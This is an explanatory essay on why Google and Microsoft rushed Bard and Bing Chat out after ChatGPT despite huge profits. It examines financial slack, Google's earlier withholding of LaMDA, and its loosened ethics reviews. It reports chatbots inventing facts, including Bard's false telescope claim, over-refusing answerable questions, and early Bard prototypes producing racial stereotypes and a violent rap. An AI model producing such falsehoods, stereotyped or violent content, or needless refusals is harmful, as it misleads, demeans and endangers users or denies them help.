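# Profitable incumbents rushing AI launches after ChatGPT: Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat

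## What happened after ChatGPT appeared, and how rich were Google and Microsoft?

OpenAI, a research lab with Microsoft among its investors, put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Within four months, in early 2023, Google released a chatbot called Bard and Microsoft released one called Bing Chat. Both companies were incumbents, established firms that already earned large profits. Google earned most of its profits from advertising beside search results, and Microsoft earned most of its from software and cloud computing. Some people who worked for or with the two companies had said the new chatbots were not ready, but both companies released them anyway. The episode therefore comes up in arguments about whether a company with plenty of money will take its time releasing AI products.

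### How a chatbot answers a question

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened Bard to the public, explains roughly how such a model works. It is a "prediction engine" that takes a prompt and writes a reply one word at a time, choosing each word from those likely to come next. Always choosing the most likely word makes replies dull, so the designers allow some randomness. A chatbot lets a person use such a model through a conversation window, asking questions and following up on the replies.

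Turning the bare model into a usable chatbot takes further training. OpenAI (2022) reported that it built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train another program, a reward model, to score replies roughly as a person would. Over several rounds, the company adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

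Nothing in the procedure checks a reply against the facts. OpenAI admitted at the launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", partly because this kind of training has no source of truth. OpenAI added that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Google gave a small example of the same fault in its own post. In a list of easy indoor plants, Bard had given the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*.

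Although ChatGPT makes things up, it could worry Google, the owner of the world's main search engine, because it answers questions directly instead of returning links for the user to read. Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022), published nine days after ChatGPT's release, used a recipe for chocolate chip cookies as an example. ChatGPT gave a short, clear recipe, while Google gave links to long blog posts that a reader had to scroll through first. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days.

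Chatbots threatened Google's advertising business. Google charged advertisers for clicks on the advertisements that appeared with search results, and advertising made up more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, according to the *New York Times* reporters Grant and Metz. They quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a startup with similar technology, who said that someone who gets "the perfect answer to each query" has no reason to click on an advertisement. A good chatbot from a rival could therefore draw people away from Google's search engine, while one from Google itself could keep those users but reduce how often they clicked on advertisements.

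In December 2022 nobody could be sure that either would happen, and Google's managers had to decide what to do without knowing. ChatGPT did not name the sources of what it wrote, and Ina Fried of Axios warned that it could be "confidently wrong". Axios told its readers that the future had not arrived yet.

### From ChatGPT to Bard in sixteen weeks

Google reacted within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Grant and Metz reported that its management had declared an internal "code red" and moved staff onto new AI products. The news was public by 21 December, when Hemmadi (2022) relayed it in a briefing, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*.

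The two products followed in early February, a day apart. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, recalled that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, had just told investors that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon". He announced Bard four days after Alphabet's results came out. The next day Microsoft showed a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat function that ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT's. Bass (2023), writing for Bloomberg, called Microsoft's search and browsing services "little-used" and said the company aimed to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch event, "We're going to move fast," according to Goldman (2023) in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered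 Bing*.

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free "research preview" | 0 |
| 21 December 2022 | The press reports Google's "code red" | 21 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and opens it to "trusted testers" | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat as a limited preview with a waiting list | 69 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to sign-ups in the US and the UK | 111 |

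In February, both firms began with limited releases, giving a restricted group access before everyone else. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, wrote that wider access to Bard would come "in the coming weeks", after Google had combined outside feedback with its own tests. Microsoft (2023) let anyone try sample queries on the Bing website, put those who wanted more on a waiting list, and promised to extend the preview to "millions in the coming weeks". On 7 February, few members of the public could converse with either chatbot. Ordinary people could not sign up for Bard until six weeks after its announcement, and then only in two countries.

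A limited release is a form of caution, and anyone who says the firms "rushed" has to take that into account. But a firm can still rush a limited release, because not having to serve everyone yet lets it announce the product early.

### Money and time are different things

The argument about the two launches depends on financial slack, which is money a firm could spend or forgo without endangering its business. Profit, cash and easy borrowing all count towards it. Financial slack is different from lead time, which is how long a firm can wait before a rival offers something as good. A small company with a strong patent may have years of lead time but no cash, while a giant with billions in cash may have only a month before a competitor matches its product.

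The slack view is that financial slack alone makes a firm careful about what it releases. The reasoning is that a startup has to ship something before its money runs out, whereas a rich company can pay for another six months of tests.

Google and Microsoft were each making more than $70bn a year in operating profit when ChatGPT appeared. Each released a chatbot within four months, although some of its staff or partners had said the product was not ready. Their haste suggests that financial slack alone does not make firms careful.

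This argument depends on Google and Microsoft having been profitable, and on the people who decided to launch Bard and Bing Chat having had real slack at the time. The companies' profits are a matter of public record.

### What the accounts show

Alphabet, in its annual report for 2022, recorded revenue of $282.8bn and operating income of $74.8bn. Operating income is the profit from a firm's operations before interest and tax. Divided by revenue it gives the operating margin, which was 26%. The line that Alphabet labels "Google Search & other" brought in $162.45bn, or 57% of all revenue. (The label covers some advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well, so it overstates search proper by an amount that Alphabet does not break out.)

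Alphabet (2023) reported on 2 February, four days before the Bard announcement, that it held $113.8bn in cash and securities it could readily sell, against long-term debt of $14.7bn. Its operations brought in $91.5bn of cash during 2022. After it spent $31.5bn on data centres, buildings and equipment, about $60bn remained, and it used $59.3bn of that to buy back its own shares.

The buybacks are perhaps the best evidence of slack in the accounts. A high profit figure may hide commitments that a firm cannot escape, but a firm can stop buying shares back from its shareholders whenever it likes. Alphabet's managers judged that it could run its business without the $59bn it spent this way.

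ChatGPT appeared in the middle of Microsoft's fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 June 2023. In its annual filing for that year, Microsoft reported revenue of $211.9bn and operating income of $88.5bn, up from $198.3bn and $83.4bn the year before. Its operating margin was about 42% in both years, well above Alphabet's. It held roughly $105bn in cash and short-term investments at the start of the fiscal year and $104bn nine months later, according to a quarterly filing.

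| In billions of dollars | Alphabet 2021 | Alphabet 2022 | Microsoft fiscal 2022 | Microsoft fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 257.6 | 282.8 | 198.3 | 211.9 |
| Operating income | 78.7 | 74.8 | 83.4 | 88.5 |
| Operating margin | 31% | 26% | 42% | 42% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 139.6 (end of year) | 113.8 (end of year) | 104.8 (30 June 2022) | 104.4 (31 March 2023) |

An accounting change slightly inflated Microsoft's operating margin for fiscal 2023. In July 2022 the company decided to assume that its servers would last six years instead of four, which spread their cost over a longer period and added $3.7bn to that year's operating income. Without the change, the margin would have been about 40%, which is still extraordinary, and the two-point difference doesn't affect the argument.

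The firms differed much more in their reliance on search. According to Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors on the afternoon of the Bing launch, the company had earned nearly $18bn from advertising of all kinds in the previous twelve months, less than a tenth of its revenue. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, described Microsoft as "a very small share player" in search. Google, by contrast, earned more than half of its revenue from search.

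### What a delay would have cost Google

If delaying Bard for more tests had cost Google 1% of a year's search revenue of $162.45bn, the loss would have been about $1.6bn, or a little over 2% of operating income of $74.8bn.

Even this estimate is probably too high for a loss of that size, because it treats every lost dollar of revenue as a lost dollar of profit. Google pays browser makers, phone companies and mobile carriers for sending it searches, and some of those payments would have fallen along with the revenue. In 2022 Alphabet spent $1.6bn about every ten days buying back its own shares. It also expected to spend between $1.9bn and $2.3bn on severance and related charges for the staff it was about to lay off.

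The 1% figure is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and readers can substitute their own. At 5%, the cost would be about $8bn, or 11% of operating income. That would have made for a bad year and angered some shareholders, but it would not have endangered the company.

The calculation changes if the loss continues after the delay ends. If users who switched to a rival's chatbot never came back, and Google permanently lost a tenth of its search revenue, it would lose about $16bn in the first year, equal to more than a fifth of its operating income, and a similar amount every year after. Cash reserves are not meant to cover a recurring loss of that size. Google's accounts can therefore show that it could easily afford a delay, but not how long it could have waited before the loss became permanent.

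The same calculation gives an even smaller number for Microsoft. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief of the division that runs Bing, told investors on the launch-day call that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2bn of revenue. If waiting had caused Microsoft to miss out on a full point of market share for a year, it would have forgone about 1% of its revenue. This would have been revenue from customers it had yet to win, whereas Google risked losing existing customers by waiting.

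### Did the managers feel rich?

A defender of the slack view could accept all these numbers but object that annual accounts cover a whole year. The people running a firm may be looking at the last three months, which looked bad at Alphabet.

Google's revenue grew by 41% in 2021 but by only 10% in 2022, and by just 1% in the final quarter, when ChatGPT came out. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, search revenue fell from $43.3bn to $42.6bn, YouTube's advertising revenue fell by about 8%, and operating income fell by 17%. The company also had about 34,000 more employees than a year before, an increase of more than a fifth. A strong dollar explains a good part of the slowdown, since revenue for the quarter would have grown by 7% at constant exchange rates. ChatGPT can hardly have caused it, since it was available for only one of the three months. Still, anyone at Google who read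 the quarterly figures in January 2023 saw the main business shrinking in dollar terms just as newspapers were asking whether it had a future.

Microsoft and Alphabet both announced layoffs in January, while they were preparing to show their chatbots. On 18 January Microsoft said it would cut about 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce, and took a $1.2bn charge, including $800m for severance. Alphabet said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6% of its workforce.

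At Microsoft the weakness sat close to Bing. The company counts Bing's advertising in a division that also sells Windows, Xbox and its own devices. Over fiscal 2023 Windows licence revenue from PC makers fell by 25% and device revenue by 24%, and the operating income of the division fell by a fifth, from $20.5bn to $16.5bn, even as the company's total rose. Search and news advertising was one of the few parts of that division to grow, by 11% before payments to partners are counted in. It is easy to imagine that the heads of a shrinking division saw its growing part differently from the way an outsider with the group accounts would. (This is a guess about people's state of mind, and the filing can support only the numbers.)

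Both companies were also promising to control costs. Pichai told shareholders on 2 February that Alphabet was working to "re-engineer our cost structure in a durable way", and Ruth Porat, his chief financial officer, said that the savings would support investment in the company's "highest growth priorities". Microsoft explained its cuts similarly, saying it would match its costs to its revenue, keep hiring in strategic areas, and move money and people to where it expected growth.

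It is harder to establish what investors wanted, but the questions on Microsoft's launch-day call give some idea. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said many investors were wondering what would happen to the profit forecast if each chatbot answer cost a couple of cents and people made ten billion searches a day. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan was already expecting competitors to answer ChatGPT "in the coming days and weeks". AI had also been a large topic on Alphabet's results call a few days before. MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 4Q'22 Earnings Update*, an investor's newsletter, attributed this to speculation that AI might threaten Google's search profits. Two analysts and one newsletter are thin evidence, but they suggest that people who followed these companies for a living wanted both lower costs and AI products soon.

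Outside shareholders could not have forced Alphabet to rush out an AI product. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 51.2% of the votes at the end of 2022, and the company's annual report warned that this "limits or severely restricts" other shareholders' influence. Alphabet was therefore at least as able as any other large public company to make impatient investors wait. But it recorded $19.4bn of stock-based pay in 2022, so many of its employees had a personal interest in the share price.

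This may partly rescue the slack view. If the view is that people take care when they *feel* secure, then early 2023 was a poor time to test it. Colleagues were losing their jobs, quarterly figures were falling, and a 26% margin feels less secure to someone who remembers 31%.

But the firms did not behave as if they felt short of money. In the weak last quarter of 2022, Alphabet spent $15.4bn buying back its own shares, more than in the same quarter of 2021. Managers afraid of running low on cash would have cut that spending first. Alphabet's layoffs don't show a shortage of money either, because losing 12,000 people would still have left it with around 178,000 employees, up from 156,500 at the end of 2021. The cuts reversed about a third of one year's growth. At Microsoft, Hood told analysts that she expected the new Bing to add to profit, even after the higher cost of running it.

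It seems more likely that the managers felt rich but uncertain about growth. In Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), Nadella told shareholders of record revenue and wrote in the same letter that "maximum enterprise value gets created during platform shifts like this one", meaning moments when customers change what they use, such as the arrival of the web or the smartphone. The unnamed Google executive whom Grant and Metz quoted in December 2022 sounded more anxious, describing the company's response to chatbots as make or break for its future. Neither was talking about that year's profit, and another $50bn in the bank might not have calmed them.

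## Why had Google kept its chatbots unreleased before ChatGPT?

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it kept both that chatbot and its successor from the public. This is the best evidence for the slack view, because a very rich company chose to wait even though some of its engineers badly wanted to launch.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google presented Meena, the first of these chatbots, in January 2020, after training it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social-media conversations. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes how Google tested it. Crowd workers chatted with Meena and several older chatbots, and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply such as "I don't know" makes sense in almost any conversation but isn't specific to it. Meena's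 score, the average of the two percentages, was 79%, well above the other chatbots' scores and not far below the 86% that people got.

The score did not cover bias or safety. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing even a research demo to outsiders, because of the challenges in those areas.

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Fox Business, describes how two of Meena's developers sought wider access to the chatbot. Daniel De Freitas had started it as a side project, and Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to release a public demo. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the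 project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused even a limited release because the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai played two recorded conversations at Google's annual conference, in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found a chatbot startup. Pichai had asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA.

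LaMDA had faults. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) described the company's attempts to measure the model's safety as "very early work" and acknowledged that language models often make plausible statements that contradict known facts. When Google opened LaMDA to outsiders in August 2022, it admitted small groups of Android users in the US through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator* (2022). The app had three set exercises, List It, Imagine It and Talk About It (Android Central, *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills*), while ChatGPT, released three months later, let users type in anything.

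Google also explained its restraint before ChatGPT's release gave it a motive to present slowness as prudence. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) recounts an interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, from early November 2022, about four weeks before the release. Ghahramani said Google did not want people to produce material "en masse without any controls" at that stage, and that it would not be responsible "for us to be the people driving that".

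### Who could refuse a release?

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon identify objects in drone footage. The principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that Google promised not to build. They didn't define how safe a product had to be, so someone at Google had to decide case by case.

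Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes how the company reviewed products before release. Product teams had their own privacy and safety specialists. A central Responsible Innovation group, which began with half a dozen full-time staff, ran release reviews for the rest of the company. Its reviewers weighed a product's likely benefits against its harms, consulted experts on privacy, security or fairness, and applied precedents from earlier cases. They could approve a product, with or without conditions, or reject it.

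Google escalated cases that might affect several products to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, which made the final decision. In 2021 the council ruled that Google could cautiously continue research on large language models but should not launch one without a full review. LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews by late 2022, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

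Google lost business by refusing some AI projects. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report republished by Euronews, describes a financial firm that wanted Google's cloud division to build an AI system in 2020 for deciding whom to lend to. The division hoped to get into a new market early, with potential yearly sales in the billions. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The Advanced Technology Review Council also held back services that claimed to read emotions from faces.

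The lending decision is a strong example for the slack view. Google saw a large market and had a paying customer, but turned the money down on ethical grounds. A startup with six months of cash would have found that much harder. Still, Google gave up only a business it did not yet have, and its search revenue was never at stake.

Google reported that most of the hundreds of reviews in 2022 ended in approval, provided the team adopted the reviewers' suggestions. The reviewers may have been lenient, or they may have improved products early enough to make refusals unnecessary. Google did not publish enough for an outsider to judge.

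### What Pichai and Dean told their staff

About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked their managers at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA "for a while". Newsio (2022) reposted CNBC's account of the answers.

Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, said the company had similar technology but that mistakes would do it more harm. Google had billions of users who expected to trust its answers, while ChatGPT had just passed one million users. Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively. He also said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout because it could "make stuff up", and joked that a model might say elephants lay the largest eggs.

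Dean gave two reasons to wait. False answers can hurt the people who believe them, and they can hurt Google's reputation. These reasons lead to different behaviour once a rival has released a faulty chatbot and the public has loved it.

### Six explanations for the delay

Former employees, reporters and analysts have suggested or hinted at several other motives. The table shows what each would lead one to expect.

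| Explanation | Before ChatGPT, Google would... | After ChatGPT, Google would... |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about harm | hold back any risky model, whether or not it affected search | keep its standard and wait until a model met it |
| Fear for the brand | hold back anything that might embarrass it | release once the public forgave chatbots' errors, or once looking slow was more embarrassing |
| Fear for search advertising | hold back chatbots that answer questions, but not other AI products | release, because a rival might take the users anyway |
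| Disputes with publishers | hold back products that summarise websites without sending readers to them | add links, or keep the chatbot apart from search |
| Antitrust exposure | avoid products that tightened its hold on search | move more freely, since a strong rival weakens the charge of monopoly |
| Slow bureaucracy | be late even with harmless products | speed up only if managers removed steps |

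Google also held back Imagen, a model that drew images from written descriptions, which helps to separate these explanations. Imagen did not answer search queries or take readers from news sites, so fear of losing advertising and disputes with publishers would not explain that decision. Google's tests found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

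Rivals' products were influencing what Google allowed even before ChatGPT. Google at first blocked Imagen from drawing people, even for its own staff. Staff complained, especially because other companies' models could do it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing program could pick out the photorealistic ones. After that test, they allowed images of people as long as no realistic face appeared.

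Concern about harm and fear for the brand could each explain why Google held back Imagen, but insiders' accounts favour the second. In *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a *Washington Post* report syndicated in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, employees said they were frustrated that Google never turned its most advanced AI into products because it feared bad publicity. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" (Brin 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports his explanation that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". In 2024 he had also called Google "too timid to deploy" language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*.

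Hindsight may have shaped Brin's account. He was speaking years later, after chatbots had become popular, when Google's fear looked more foolish than it had in 2021. He also blamed the delay on Google investing too little in the technology and not taking it seriously enough. If he is right about that, neglect explains part of the delay that might otherwise be attributed to caution.

There is also decent evidence that Google feared for its search advertising. The *Journal*'s sources said that executives worried about the search business as well as Google's reputation, and the *Post* listed lost advertising space among the company's reasons not to hurry. (Giving a single answer may also make Google liable if that answer is harmful or plagiarised.) In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who worked at Google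 until 2022, denied that Google had been cautious and said it was unwilling to undermine its own revenue.

Suleyman later gave a more mixed account in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, recalling that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics", who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent things, and would damage search. By then he ran the AI business at Microsoft, a Google competitor, but his recollection is believable because it includes more than one motive. Managers worried about either false answers or advertising revenue would have voted to wait.

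The evidence that bureaucracy held the chatbots back is weaker. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers had such trouble getting access to Google's best models that they often tried ideas on other companies' models first (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, syndicated by Insurance Journal, 2023). This would slow any product down, but it can't be the whole explanation, because management did respond to Meena's developers, and said no.

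Google's executives wanted to avoid upsetting website owners, but their reported remarks came after ChatGPT and were about adding AI answers to search results. The antitrust explanation has even less support. The US government was suing Google over its dominance of search, and *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), a news story about Bard, became an exhibit in the case. Google's lawyers may well have worried about how a chatbot would look to a judge, but nobody involved has said publicly that this delayed a release.

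Fear for the brand best explains why Google kept its chatbots unreleased. It also fits Google's handling of Imagen and the insiders' accounts. Some reviewers surely cared about harm for its own sake, and others had reason to agree with them because they feared for Google's advertising business.

### The limits of the earlier caution

Google's caution before ChatGPT had serious gaps, most obviously in how it treated internal critics. Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, refused in late 2020 to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and complained about the matter in an email to colleagues. She said Google fired her for this. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. Mitchell was gone from Google by February 2021, and Samy Bengio, who had overseen both women's work, left for a competitor.

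Google promised that May to double its AI ethics team. But one former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged fairness work as a distraction from "real work", and that it had counted against the employee in a performance review. Gebru told the *Post* that those who warned of harm had never had power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

Ethics reviews were also less strict than the organisation chart suggests. Two employees told Bloomberg that they were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, cloud products and deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Google gave a similar description in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, writing that a team "can request" a review before a launch.

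Large language models were an exception, at least on paper, because of the council's 2021 ruling. But the council consisted of senior executives, including some from the product and business sides. It had no independence from them, so it could protect the public only as long as they wanted to wait. An outside body might have had some independence, but Google had disbanded the external advisory council it announced in 2019.

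Gebru attributed the slow releases to Google's lack of a business reason strong enough to risk its reputation. On this view, the ethics reviewers got their way mostly when the business side had little desire to launch.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Google's wealth cannot by itself explain why it held LaMDA back and then announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, so soon after ChatGPT's release. Google was very rich in 2021, when it refused to promise De Freitas and Shazeer a release, and roughly as rich in 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

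Better technology probably doesn't explain the whole change, because Google announced Bard only two months after Dean's remarks. Google did say it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But when the *Journal* asked about Bard, the company said it often reassesses the conditions for a release and, with so much excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, although some of its own reviewers had judged it not ready.

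ChatGPT created a competitive threat, but it also changed other things that could explain Google's decision to release a chatbot. It showed that millions of people wanted one, which Google could have learned from a popular product that posed no danger to search. It also showed that the public would put up with invented answers, which lowered the risk to Google's brand. Concern about harm could also support a different decision after ChatGPT, because releasing another faulty chatbot adds less harm when one is already widely used. Ghahramani had objected to Google being "the people driving that", but by December another company was already doing it.

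Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient, said that the company had considered a release that May and had planned a full one for the end of the year. He is the only source for this and has a grievance against Google, but AI Test Kitchen does look like a step towards a wider launch. ChatGPT may have changed when Google launched and what standard it applied more than whether it intended to launch.

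The comparison also doesn't rule out that money helped Google to wait in the first place. A startup with Meena in 2020 might have had to sell it to whoever would pay, while Google could keep it in the laboratory and rely on search revenue. Defenders of the slack view can still claim that wealth makes a company careful as long as no rival threatens it. But they would be giving up a lot, since the belief that rich companies will take their time matters most when those companies have rivals.

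## What did Google change in order to release Bard?

Google sped up its reviews and relaxed some of its standards before releasing Bard in March 2023. It already had LaMDA when ChatGPT came out, so it did not have to build a chatbot from scratch, but its own rules restricted the release of one. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council, its committee of senior executives for difficult cases, had ruled that Google should not launch a large language model without a full review. Bard did go through a review, but the head of Google's review group held that reviewers had no say in whether it should launch.

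### Nine days in December

Pichai denies declaring the "code red" of December 2022, though news stories often credit him with it. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), an account of his first long interview after ChatGPT's release, says that someone in management declared it and that Pichai "swears it wasn't him". *Google's search dominance made it complacent—until now* (Meyer, 2023) notes that Pichai had disowned the phrase without denying that the code red happened.

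Not much depends on who chose the words, because Pichai gave the order that mattered. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, calling in four employees at 1pm on a Friday shortly before Christmas. They had spent weeks preparing slides for a meeting of executives about the safety of Google's products. Walker told them that the agenda had changed and that they would spend the next few days making new slides. Within nine days, Pichai had decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately. (The ninth day after ChatGPT's release was Friday 9 December, so this was probably the afternoon in question.)

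In the same two weeks, Pichai and Dean were telling employees that the technology was not ready. They may have meant it, since a company can believe its current model is unfit for the public and still order its engineers to produce a fit one soon. But the order to hurry made it harder for anyone to say later that the model was still unfit.

Walker then had to win over the review council, which met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He told the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and asked it to fast-track AI projects, according to an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed products, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. She recalled Walker saying, "This is the company priority,"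 and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

The *Times* reviewed a recording of Gennai, not Walker, so the wording is hers, but she was briefing her own team and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. She also said some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. When Walker asked for concerns, the people he asked had just learned what the company had decided.

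A January 2023 *Times* article, republished by Khaleej Times, reported that Google's founders, Page and Brin, also met with executives several times in December, approved plans, and pitched ideas for adding more chatbot features to the search engine. They held a majority of Alphabet's votes and could have told Google to wait.

### Faster reviews and a lower bar

The January article drew on an internal slide presentation about Google's plans to move faster. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. It had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. It also planned to find ways for the teams building AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

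Reviews can be made faster without being made less thorough, since much of a review can be time spent waiting for someone to start it, and former employees did complain about Google's bureaucracy. Self-review and a recalibrated level of risk are harder to defend this way, because self-review lets a team with a deadline judge its own work, and recalibration changes how much risk counts as acceptable.

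Google was fairly open about the second change in the presentation. For a planned demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features, it prioritized accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products it set a lower standard and would try to "curb" toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, as Khaleej Times put it. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, all of which could lead to court cases against the company.

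According to the Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, Google scores its products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. In some categories, such as child safety, engineers had to reach 100%, and Gennai did not propose to change that. But she told her group at a December meeting that Google might not have time for perfection in other categories. For "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, she said a product at "80, 85 percent, or something" might be good enough to launch.

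Gennai justified the compromise by the need to release products faster. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, she offered no evidence that 85% was safe enough. There is still a reasonable case for the compromise, because no language model is free of bias and requiring 99% might have prevented any chatbot from ever being released. It also makes sense to be strictest where children are at risk. Bloomberg didn't explain how Google calculated the scores or whether it ever made 85% a formal threshold, so an outsider can't tell what the missing 15% would have contained.

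Former employees described faults in early prototypes of Bard to *Wired*, which spoke to more than 50 current and former employees for *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (2025). One recalled that the prototypes fell back on "comically bad racial stereotypes", according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025). Asked for the biography of anyone with an Indian name, a prototype would describe a Bollywood actor, and it would describe a man with a Chinese name as a computer scientist. Another former employee asked for a rap about throwing car batteries into the ocean and got verses about tying people to the batteries so that they would drown.

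### A hundred days

Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told *Wired* that Google had given it 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Quartz reported the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, which met the deadline if the 100 days began on 11 December, within a few days of the council's meeting.

A Responsible Innovation review typically took months. According to Android Authority's summary of the *Wired* report, Google pushed for a shorter one, and the reviewers could not keep up with Bard's new models and features even working evenings and weekends. Google overruled those who raised concerns to try to delay the launch. The company replied that "no teams that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching.

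Google could easily have paid for a few dozen more reviewers, which could have helped. It did use its size for testing. Pichai told employees in March that about 80,000 of them had tried Bard, along with 10,000 outside testers, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). Few startups could have found that many testers. But the staff responsible for judging the test results were overstretched, and in January Google had laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs.

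If Google had hired more reviewers in December, they would have needed time to learn the work. Some faults also appear only after long use. Spare money can pay for more testing each week, but Google had fixed the number of weeks.

### The telescope advertisement

Google announced Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft had planned to unveil the new Bing, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Google had feared looking careless, but now it had to worry about looking slow, as some observers thought the announcement was overdue. Peers wrote in The Information's *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals* that Google was "finally waking up" and added, "It's about time."

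The announcement came with an advertisement in which someone asked Bard what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile took the first such pictures in 2004, years before the Webb launched.

On 8 February, after the press noticed Bard's wrong answer about a planet, Alphabet's shares fell sharply and the company lost about $100bn in market value. That is more than its operating profit for 2022, but the comparison overstates the damage, because a fall in market value costs the company no cash and shares can recover. Investors were also reacting to Microsoft's demonstration of Bing the day before, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to each.

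Google had good reason to test Bard for longer if investors were punishing the error, but to launch quickly if they were afraid of Microsoft. A Google employee who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) that week that the company had accelerated project timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

Google's staff asked about the advertisement at a company-wide meeting on 2 March, according to *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which draws on CNBC's report. One employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had happened. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. This was true, but it hardly explains the mistake, since Google chose the example and could have checked the answer. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake".

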